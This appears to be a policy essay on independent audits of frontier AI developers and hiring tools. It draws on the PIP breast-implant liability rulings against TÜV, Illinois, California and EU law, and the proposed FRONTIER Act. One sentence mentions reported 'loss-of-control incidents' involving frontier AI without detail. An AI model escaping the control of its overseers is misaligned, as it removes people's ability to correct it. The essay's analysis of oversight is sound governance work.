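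Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have found the fraud if it had inspected PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, asked the EU's top court what the medical-devices directive required of notified bodies.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), known as *Schmitt*, held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court also held that the purpose of their work was to protect the end users of devices, but that national law determines when a careless notified body must compensate those users.

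Schmitt herself lost when the case returned to Germany in June 2017, but a later ruling supported the principle she had fought for. A health insurer that had paid for operations on 26 women also sued TÜV, for about €50,000, and lost in the lower courts. On appeal, the Bundesgerichtshof rejected the argument that TÜV's contract with PIP protected patients, because PIP had made the contract to get its products onto the market (*Urteil VII ZR 151/18*, 2020). But it held that the rules on notified bodies existed partly to protect patients, so a patient could in principle claim damages from a body that broke them. It sent the case back to the lower court.

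### The warning sign in the purchase records

French courts had much better evidence of what TÜV could have noticed. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a criminal investigation found that PIP bought none of the authorised gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from its database but had not falsified the records for the authorised gel. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in audits from November 2004 onwards.

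The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld the finding that this mismatch was an obvious anomaly and that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance. An unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew auditors were coming. The auditors could also have asked the gel's only authorised supplier how much it had delivered.

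A second ruling that day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), criticised auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary for playing down problems they found, recommending that PIP keep its certification, and growing steadily closer to the company. The court also allowed claims from users outside the EU and claims for anxiety from women whose implants had not visibly failed.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) presents TÜV as another victim of PIP. PIP systematically concealed the evidence, and French criminal courts convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding TÜV. TÜV adds that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. These points explain why the fraud was hard to see in the factory, but they are a weak defence given that PIP had left its purchase records unaltered and the auditors said they had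 checked them.

The women's compensation remained unsettled. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had held TÜV responsible for implants made from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the court thought TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question of damages to an appeal court in Lyon.

### What the cases would mean for an AI auditor

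The closest parallel in an audit of a frontier developer might be a computing bill far too large for the training runs the company had listed. Under the reasoning in the French cases, an auditor who had read the bill would have to ask what the rest of the computing power was for. The auditor would not be liable simply because the developer had deceived it.

Under this approach, a careless auditor might be safer from lawsuits than a thorough one, because an auditor who reads fewer records will see fewer warning signs. A law that relies on warning signs must therefore also set the minimum checks auditors must carry out. In the example, it should require every auditor of a frontier developer to compare computing records with the list of training runs.

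The AI Act also relies on notified bodies, so the rulings are likely to influence claims about certified AI systems. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* considers what *Schmitt* means for private certification more generally. But most hiring tools won't involve a notified body, so rejected applicants will usually have no certifier to sue.

A claim in Illinois would face more obstacles. The Illinois General Assembly ruled out private lawsuits for violations of the Act but preserved people's rights under existing law, so an injured person could still try an ordinary negligence claim. American courts have long been reluctant to let outsiders sue accountants for careless audits. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court feared that accountants would face unlimited claims from people they had never heard of. Courts have sometimes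 been more willing to allow claims for physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who slipped in new shoes sue the magazine that gave them its seal of approval.

The injured person would also have to show that a careful audit would have prevented the harm. This was comparatively easy with PIP, because the company could not lawfully sell its implants without TÜV's certificate. In Illinois, an adverse audit does not stop a developer from releasing or using a model, so the auditor could argue, and might well be right, that the developer would have carried on regardless.

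### A developer that disputes a finding it must publish

Disputes between companies and their auditors are more likely than lawsuits from the public. Suppose a developer in Illinois receives its audit report on 1 March 2029. The auditor has found that the company released a model without running a promised test of whether the model could help make biological weapons. The developer replies that it ran the test under a different name, and sends the auditor the logs.

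The developer must publish the report by 31 March. The Act contains no procedure for disputing a finding and doesn't extend the deadline during a dispute. The developer can't redact a finding just because it disagrees, since redaction is permitted only for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

The developer can publish a reply alongside the report. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest and reasonable reply would therefore not break the ban, even if it later proved wrong. The auditor must also explain each material deviation and its rationale in the report, which is a reason to ask for the developer's account before finishing it.

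If the logs show that the right test was run on the right model, the auditor should correct the report. The Act doesn't specify what happens to the original report. If the developer publishes only the corrected one, readers can't tell whether the auditor changed its mind because of evidence or pressure. The developer should have to publish both, with the auditor's reason for the change.

The logs might instead show that the developer tested an earlier version of the model. The two sides would then agree on the facts but disagree about whether the test counted. Further checking by the auditor won't settle that, and waiting for agreement could delay the report indefinitely. The developer should publish the finding on time with its objection, and the attorney general should decide whether to take the developer to court.

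Many of these disputes could end before the 30 days begin if the developer could correct factual errors in a draft, as Brundage and colleagues propose. The developer might have 15 business days to submit corrections and have to support each one with evidence. The auditor would send the state the final report with a list of the changes the developer had requested and those the auditor had accepted. The state might then ask, for example, why an auditor had accepted 40 changes that all made the report milder.

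A developer could still dismiss the auditor before the report is final. It would then have received no report to publish, though it would need another auditor to meet its annual duty. Illinois has no equivalent of the rule for American public companies, which must disclose a change of auditor within four business days, along with any significant disagreements from the past two financial years. The former auditor states whether it agrees with the company's account.

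### How open the right of challenge should be

Allowing anyone to challenge an audit would bring in information the auditor lacks. An applicant might know that a recruiter used a higher cut-off for evening jobs, and an engineer might know that a test ran on the wrong model.

The strongest reason to let outsiders challenge audits is that appeals by companies correct only the mistakes that hurt them. Suppose that, of 100 audits, five are wrongly adverse and five wrongly favourable. If only companies can appeal, and every justified appeal succeeds, the five remaining mistakes will all favour companies. Auditors will also learn that only harsh findings lead to months of argument, which gives them another reason to be lenient.

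Challenges take up the time of scarce specialists who could be doing other audits. If 50 people disputed an audit and each dispute took two days, the auditor would spend 100 working days on them. A competitor or a campaign group could organise the complaints. Companies can do even more damage because they can afford to appeal every adverse finding and threaten to sue.

Requiring each challenge to give a specific factual reason would remove many weak ones, and the regulator could decide similar challenges together. It could also set a short deadline for errors anyone can check, such as a wrong count, and leave disagreements of judgement to the next audit. The challenge process should not delay publication, because a company that could keep a finding private by appealing would have a strong reason to appeal even with a weak argument.

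Lawsuits also put pressure on auditors. Auditors will soften their findings if they fear being sued by their clients, but the risk of claims from the public will make them look harder for problems. The law could therefore protect auditors from clients' claims over findings made in good faith, and still let injured people sue an auditor who ignored an obvious warning sign.

Even claims from the public can be too large for a small auditor to survive. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay each plaintiff €3,000 in 2021, and TÜV faced more than 8,500 opponents in its appeal to the Cour de cassation. Paying them all that amount would total about €25 million. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) later reported awards to 13 women that averaged €16,555. At that average, the total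 would be about €140 million.

TÜV Rheinland is a large company, but an AI evaluator with 20 staff would go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages. The victims would then get little, and other evaluators might refuse to audit the riskiest systems. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. A law could place a similar requirement on AI auditors and cap claims for ordinary negligence but not for fraud. This would give victims some protection without driving every small auditor out of business.

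### What follows an adverse finding that nobody disputes

A company may accept an auditor's finding and still do nothing about it. The laws differ widely in whether they allow this:

| Law | What the auditee must do | Deadline | If it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Publish the ratios | Before using the tool | No consequence under this law |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | Say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't | One month after receiving them | The European Commission may investigate and fine it |
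| Illinois SB 315 | Publish the report and a summary | 30 days after receiving the report | The attorney general may seek a penalty if the finding reveals a violation |
| EU AI Act, with a notified body | Correct the problem | Set by the notified body | It loses the certificate or faces restrictions on it |

In New York, an employer can keep using the tool whatever the audit finds, but a rejected applicant could at least cite the published ratio in a discrimination case under other laws.

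Under the DSA, a platform whose audit is not fully "positive" must take due account of the auditor's recommendations and, within a month, adopt an "audit implementation report" setting out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures it has taken to deal with the non-compliance. A platform that receives its audit on 31 August must finish the implementation report by the end of September and publish it with the audit report by the end of November.

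This is a sensible compromise, because an auditor can recommend something impractical and a platform may know a better solution. It also gives the Commission a specific promise or explanation to check. But the platform writes the report itself, and a month may be long enough only to promise a fix. A platform may also resist change after repeated adverse findings, as Pornhub did by refusing to verify ages.

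Illinois doesn't require a developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. But a developer that has no audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The state agency can separately fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement.

The Act doesn't explain how to count violations. Suppose an audit finds that a developer released five models without the tests it had promised. If each release is a separate violation, the maximum fine is $1 million plus four times $3 million, or $13 million. If the five releases count as a single failure to follow the framework, the maximum is $1 million. For a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, even $13 million is only 0.13% of that. The penalty section also doesn't provide for an order to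 stop using the untested models, and such an order could matter far more to public safety than the fine.

A legislature could combine the European and American approaches. The company would have to respond publicly to each material failure within 30 days, either promising a correction by a specific date or explaining why it refuses to make one. A regulator could reject the explanation, order a correction and, if the danger was serious, suspend use of the system until an auditor had confirmed the fix. Penalties would apply to the original violation and to any failure to make a promised correction.

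The deadline for confirming a fix must allow enough time to collect the evidence. A developer can run a missing test within weeks, but the shop in the earlier example would need many new applicants to show that its tool now treats women fairly. Even if the tool passed 80 of the next 200 men and 80 of the next 200 women, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio would run from about 0.79 to 1.27. If the shop received 40 applications a month, it would need ten months to collect that much data, so a retest after 90 days would provide very little evidence.

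## What belongs in the statute, what can be delegated, and whether to wait for standards

A regulator can order a company to correct a failure only if some rule defines failure, and frontier AI has few such agreed rules. Illinois has mandated audits from 2028 anyway, leaving auditors to find suitable standards by then. California is setting up registration and designation for auditors first and has left most mandates to later laws. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would begin with a simple audit and add a harder one once the government has licensed an auditor for it.

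### Mandates first or auditors first

The best argument for the Illinois sequence is that a fixed date makes people prepare. The law firm Cooley already advises developers to start well before 2028, because governance arrangements an auditor can check take a long time to design. Audit firms can hire and train staff knowing they will have customers. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name any, so auditors can adopt better standards as they appear without waiting for the legislature.

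The most likely failure is an audit without agreed criteria. If the first five auditors in 2028 each spend three weeks reading documents, the sixth developer can argue that this is now the generally accepted practice, and Illinois has appointed nobody to dispute that claim.

At best, a later law could require an audit in one sentence, because California's conflict rules, register and complaints system would already exist. The approach is most likely to fail by creating a system with nothing to audit. A firm deciding in 2028 whether to seek designation as an IVO will have no guaranteed customers, and developers will have little legal reason to hire it. If few firms apply, the state will have hardly any real audits on which to test its criteria.

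California and Illinois could each supply what the other lacks, but probably not in the first year. California's criteria for IVOs are due by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors will probably have no Californian designation. By the second year, an Illinois developer could choose a designated firm.

New York City's law produced few audits mainly because employers could exempt themselves and the city rarely checked. Better technical standards would have solved neither problem, and auditors already had a formula to use. The law's record is therefore weak evidence for delaying mandates until the details are ready.

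### What Europe did when its standards were late

The EU has tried both starting audits before standards were ready and waiting for standards. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the first audit year began in late August 2023, but the European Commission did not adopt its detailed audit rules until that October. Auditors had to choose many of their own benchmarks, and the reports were hard to compare. Still, the reports covered 19 services and showed the Commission and outside researchers where the criteria were weakest. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors have since given auditors a benchmark they had lacked.

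The EU waited for standards under its AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply. When the standards were late, legislators postponed the duties for hiring tools by 16 months, although Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss a deadline. The delay spared companies from guessing what the law required, but it left job applicants without the Act's protections for longer and gave companies that had prepared on time no advantage over those that had not.

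The comparison is limited because the two laws cover very different groups. A few dozen large platforms can afford to pay auditors to work out criteria, but thousands of small software providers can't, and each would do it differently. Starting before standards exist is therefore safer with frontier developers, which are few and rich, than with every company that sells a hiring tool. For the larger group, a regulator should publish at least a basic method before the audit duty begins.

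### Who wants to wait, and for what

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) argues for waiting. Its head of state government relations, David London, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that "AI standards are still developing through national and international efforts". He wants California to build on that work instead of creating a separate regime. This is a good argument against writing test methods into law now, but a much weaker one against rules on auditors' independence or access to documents, because those depend on what legislators are willing to impose, which a technical committee cannot decide.

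The Center for Democracy and Technology sees benefits in outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest, but calls effective assessment "an open technical and policy challenge". Evaluations often don't measure what assessors intend, nobody can reliably predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree about the main risks. These problems are reasons to require auditors to state their uncertainty, but a legislature can't use them to decide how long to wait, since researchers may still be working on all three in ten years.

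The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois largely addresses that concern by holding developers to frameworks they write themselves, but this allows a developer to write a framework that is easy to meet.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in a post quoted by MLex, "We prefer independent technical assessments to be required at the federal level." He wants consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information, and says California can help to establish them in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois and California laws, so their position is more than a tactic for delay, though preferring a federal law may still lead to no law at all if Congress never passes one.

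State legislators argue that waiting is also risky. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), "The time to act to control the dangers of frontier AI is now." Her office points out that much of what the public knows about this year's loss-of-control incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the choice as an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench bad policies, and acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report supports laws that generate evidence for later rules. An audit mandate can do this if the audit reports are public and the legislature uses them to revise the law. Waiting for standards produces much less evidence, because standards committees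 also need to see which methods work in real audits.

### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two separate audit duties, and the largest developers would have to meet both:

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
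|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months |
| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own framework? | Are its framework, governance and safeguards adequate? |
| Auditor | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce |
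| Frequency | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Source of the method | "Generally accepted" approaches and best practices | The IVO's own plan, which Commerce must approve, and minimum federal requirements |
| Start | One year after enactment | One year after Commerce licenses the first IVO with capacity to take a client |

The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois text and has the same gap, since the bill names nobody to decide which approaches are generally accepted. For the verification duty, the bill divides the work more carefully between the government and applicants. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and minimum requirements. Each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and metrics and explain how it would keep them up to date, and the Under Secretary would have to find every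 element adequate.

This lets methods change without a new law, but it also lets a developer look for the IVO with the most lenient approved plan. To discourage leniency, the bill would revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

Congress itself would set the criterion that safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $300 billion and it fails. No auditor can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk of something that has never happened. The bill sensibly delegates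 the methods, but auditors may be unable to measure whether a model meets the criterion.

Starting the duty only when an auditor is available is a good idea, but the trigger needs redrafting. If Commerce licensed one IVO that could take one client, every very large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year. With five such developers, four might find nobody to hire and face penalties of up to $1 million a day. If Commerce licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. It would be better to start the duty once licensed IVOs have enough capacity for all the developers, and to set a final date on which Commerce must provide assessors itself.

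The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to those models. A regulator that can adjust a threshold should be able to lower it as well as raise it.

### What federal preemption would remove

Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law on the same subject, has been the most contentious part of the federal proposals. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year ban in exchange for federal audits, in a draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)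 reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but its ban has no end date. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits of it, or incident reporting. The text would affect the main state and local laws differently:

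| Law or bill | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Survives | It concerns hiring bias, not catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Probably survive | Their duties fall on auditors, not developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Uncertain | The bill doesn't define "new" |
| California AB 1, a proposal | Blocked if California passes it after the federal law | It would impose new duties on developers |

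"New" could mean later than the federal Act or additional to it. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, reads it as taking precedence over new state laws. On that reading, the Illinois audit requirement might survive because the state enacted it in 2026. But the bill bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that existing laws are also at risk. A developer could refuse its first Illinois audit and let a court decide whether the requirement still applies, so Congress should list the laws it means to displace.

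Supporters argue that developers need one set of rules. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill's "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards". The shortage of auditors strengthens this argument, since three states with different criteria could require three teams to audit the same company. States could avoid most of that duplication without preemption by accepting each other's audits.

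The advocacy group ARI, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objects to the bill's preemption and to its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but a broken promise to test a model is not necessarily an incident.

Timing may be a more serious problem, because the ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal duties would come later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and Commerce licensed the first IVO a year later, developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until that September. States would be unable to fill the gap for those two and a half years. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption on each subject until the corresponding federal duty takes effect.

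### Where the proposals stand

| Measure | What it does about outside assessment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal executive order of June 2026 | Sets up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies | Signed, with few public details |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Requires the two audits above | In committee; no floor vote |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license IVOs | Enacted; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |
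| California AB 1, the ASSURE Act | Places state-assigned evaluators inside large developers | Introduced on 7 December |
| California SB 27 | Requires monthly reports on computing use, with independent verification | Introduced on 7 December |

*A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described the executive order as a turn towards oversight, while Broadband Breakfast described it as a retreat from stricter plans. MLex reported that by September the administration was facing criticism for keeping the details of the reviews private. Voluntary reviews can start without agreed standards, and the government may learn a lot from them. But developers can decline them, and secret results do little to help other auditors develop common methods.

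LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported a push for a committee vote in September, but the bill appears not to have advanced. If it has not passed by the time a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

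Like California, Virginia is taking up licensing before any mandate. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says that HB 797 asks a legislative commission to recommend which state agency should license IVOs. The Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, suggests that states build on the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It calls this the only generally recognised framework, which overlooks ISO/IEC 42001. Still, a shared starting point would make it easier for states to accept each other's audits.

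The ASSURE Act would go furthest. The state would assign evaluators to oversee developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, so developers could not shop for a lenient one (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill less than three months after the governor signed AB 1405, so the gap between building an audit system and using it may be short in California. In *RTFB*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill but expects its drafters to fix technical problems first.

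### Whether there are enough auditors

Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AI developers often hire away the few people with the skills to audit them. Miles Brundage, whose institute promotes such audits, proposes easing the shortage with teams that combine people from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety non-profits and universities.

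Whether there are enough auditors depends partly on when the audits take place. If eight developers each needed ten auditors for four months and all the audits began in January 2028, they would occupy 80 people at once, more than a quarter of a field of 300. If the state spread the audits evenly over the year, about 27 people could do them. Illinois gives every existing large developer the same starting date, so it risks creating an avoidable shortage. Audits of hiring tools need far more auditors in total, but statisticians without frontier AI experience can learn to do them.

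Governments can also pay for training and capacity. Interface, a European think tank, wants the EU and its member states to support a market for assessors through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own evaluation bodies. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Those reports would show legislators whether a shortage of IVOs was a real reason for delay.

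The bill's other measure to attract auditors is more doubtful. It would make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Small firms could then enter the market without risking bankruptcy. But an IVO that carelessly ignored an obvious warning sign, as TÜV did with the breast-implant maker's purchase records, would owe the victims nothing. Compulsory insurance and capped claims would be fairer to them.

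### Allocating the requirements

A statute should settle the matters on which companies and the public have opposing interests, because an agency or a private committee is easier to lobby quietly than a legislature. The statute also has to create any power to compel evidence or impose penalties. Regulations suit details that need public authority but may change every year or two. Technical standards suit test methods, which can change within months. A contract can settle practical matters between the auditor and the company, as long as it can't weaken the statute, regulations or standards.

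If a law relies on a private standard, the regulator should approve each edition before it becomes binding, and anyone subject to the law should be able to read it free of charge. A law that cites the 2025 edition will still require it after experts have abandoned it. But accepting every new edition automatically would let a private body, perhaps with many company representatives, change legal duties. The regulator also needs a secure legal footing. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the federal AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, a later administration could more easily close the office an audit regime depends on.

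| Requirement | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit, of what and by when | Statute, with thresholds the regulator can move both ways | A narrow definition can quietly exempt most companies |
| Independence and the choice of auditor | Statute, with any revenue cap in regulation | The conflict of interest is permanent, but a workable cap depends on the number of auditors |
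| Auditors' competence | Regulation | The necessary skills change with the systems |
| Access, deadlines and penalties for refusal | Statute | A private standard can't compel a company to open its records |
| Security on the premises | Contract, within limits set by regulation | The risks differ by site and by type of evidence |
| The audit criterion | Statute for the aim, regulation for the minimum content | Otherwise the company writes its own test |
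| Simple metrics, such as selection rates | Regulation | Everyone should use the same formula, but the regulator must be able to correct it |
| Tests of capabilities and safeguards | Technical standard that the regulator approves | Methods become obsolete quickly |
| Level of assurance | Statute | Companies would otherwise buy the cheapest |
| Materiality | Regulation | A serious failure looks different in hiring and in biosecurity |
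| Publication and limits on redaction | Statute, with the form in regulation | The company has most to gain from hiding a bad result |
| Challenges, corrections and penalties | Statute, with procedures in regulation | These affect legal rights |
| Timetable, staffing and fees | Contract, subject to the independence rules | Auditor and company know the practical details best |

On this allocation, a legislature need not wait for every technical standard. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised without any agreement on which tests are best. The statute could provide a fallback for whatever remains unsettled:

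> "Where the regulator has approved no standard by the date this duty begins, the auditor shall report whether the developer kept each commitment in its framework, what evidence the auditor examined, and what the auditor could not determine."

This would leave open whether the commitments were strong enough, so the regulator should also have a deadline for writing interim criteria on that question. If the standards are not ready by then, the interim criteria would apply and the audits would go ahead.

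Contracts can also require more than the law does. Brundage told Kahn that insurers, investors and large business customers might require audits before they cover, fund or buy from an AI developer. They could ask for a new test months before a standard included it, and drop it if it proved useless. But they will mostly pay to learn about risks to themselves, so the statute still has to protect people who have no contract with the developer.
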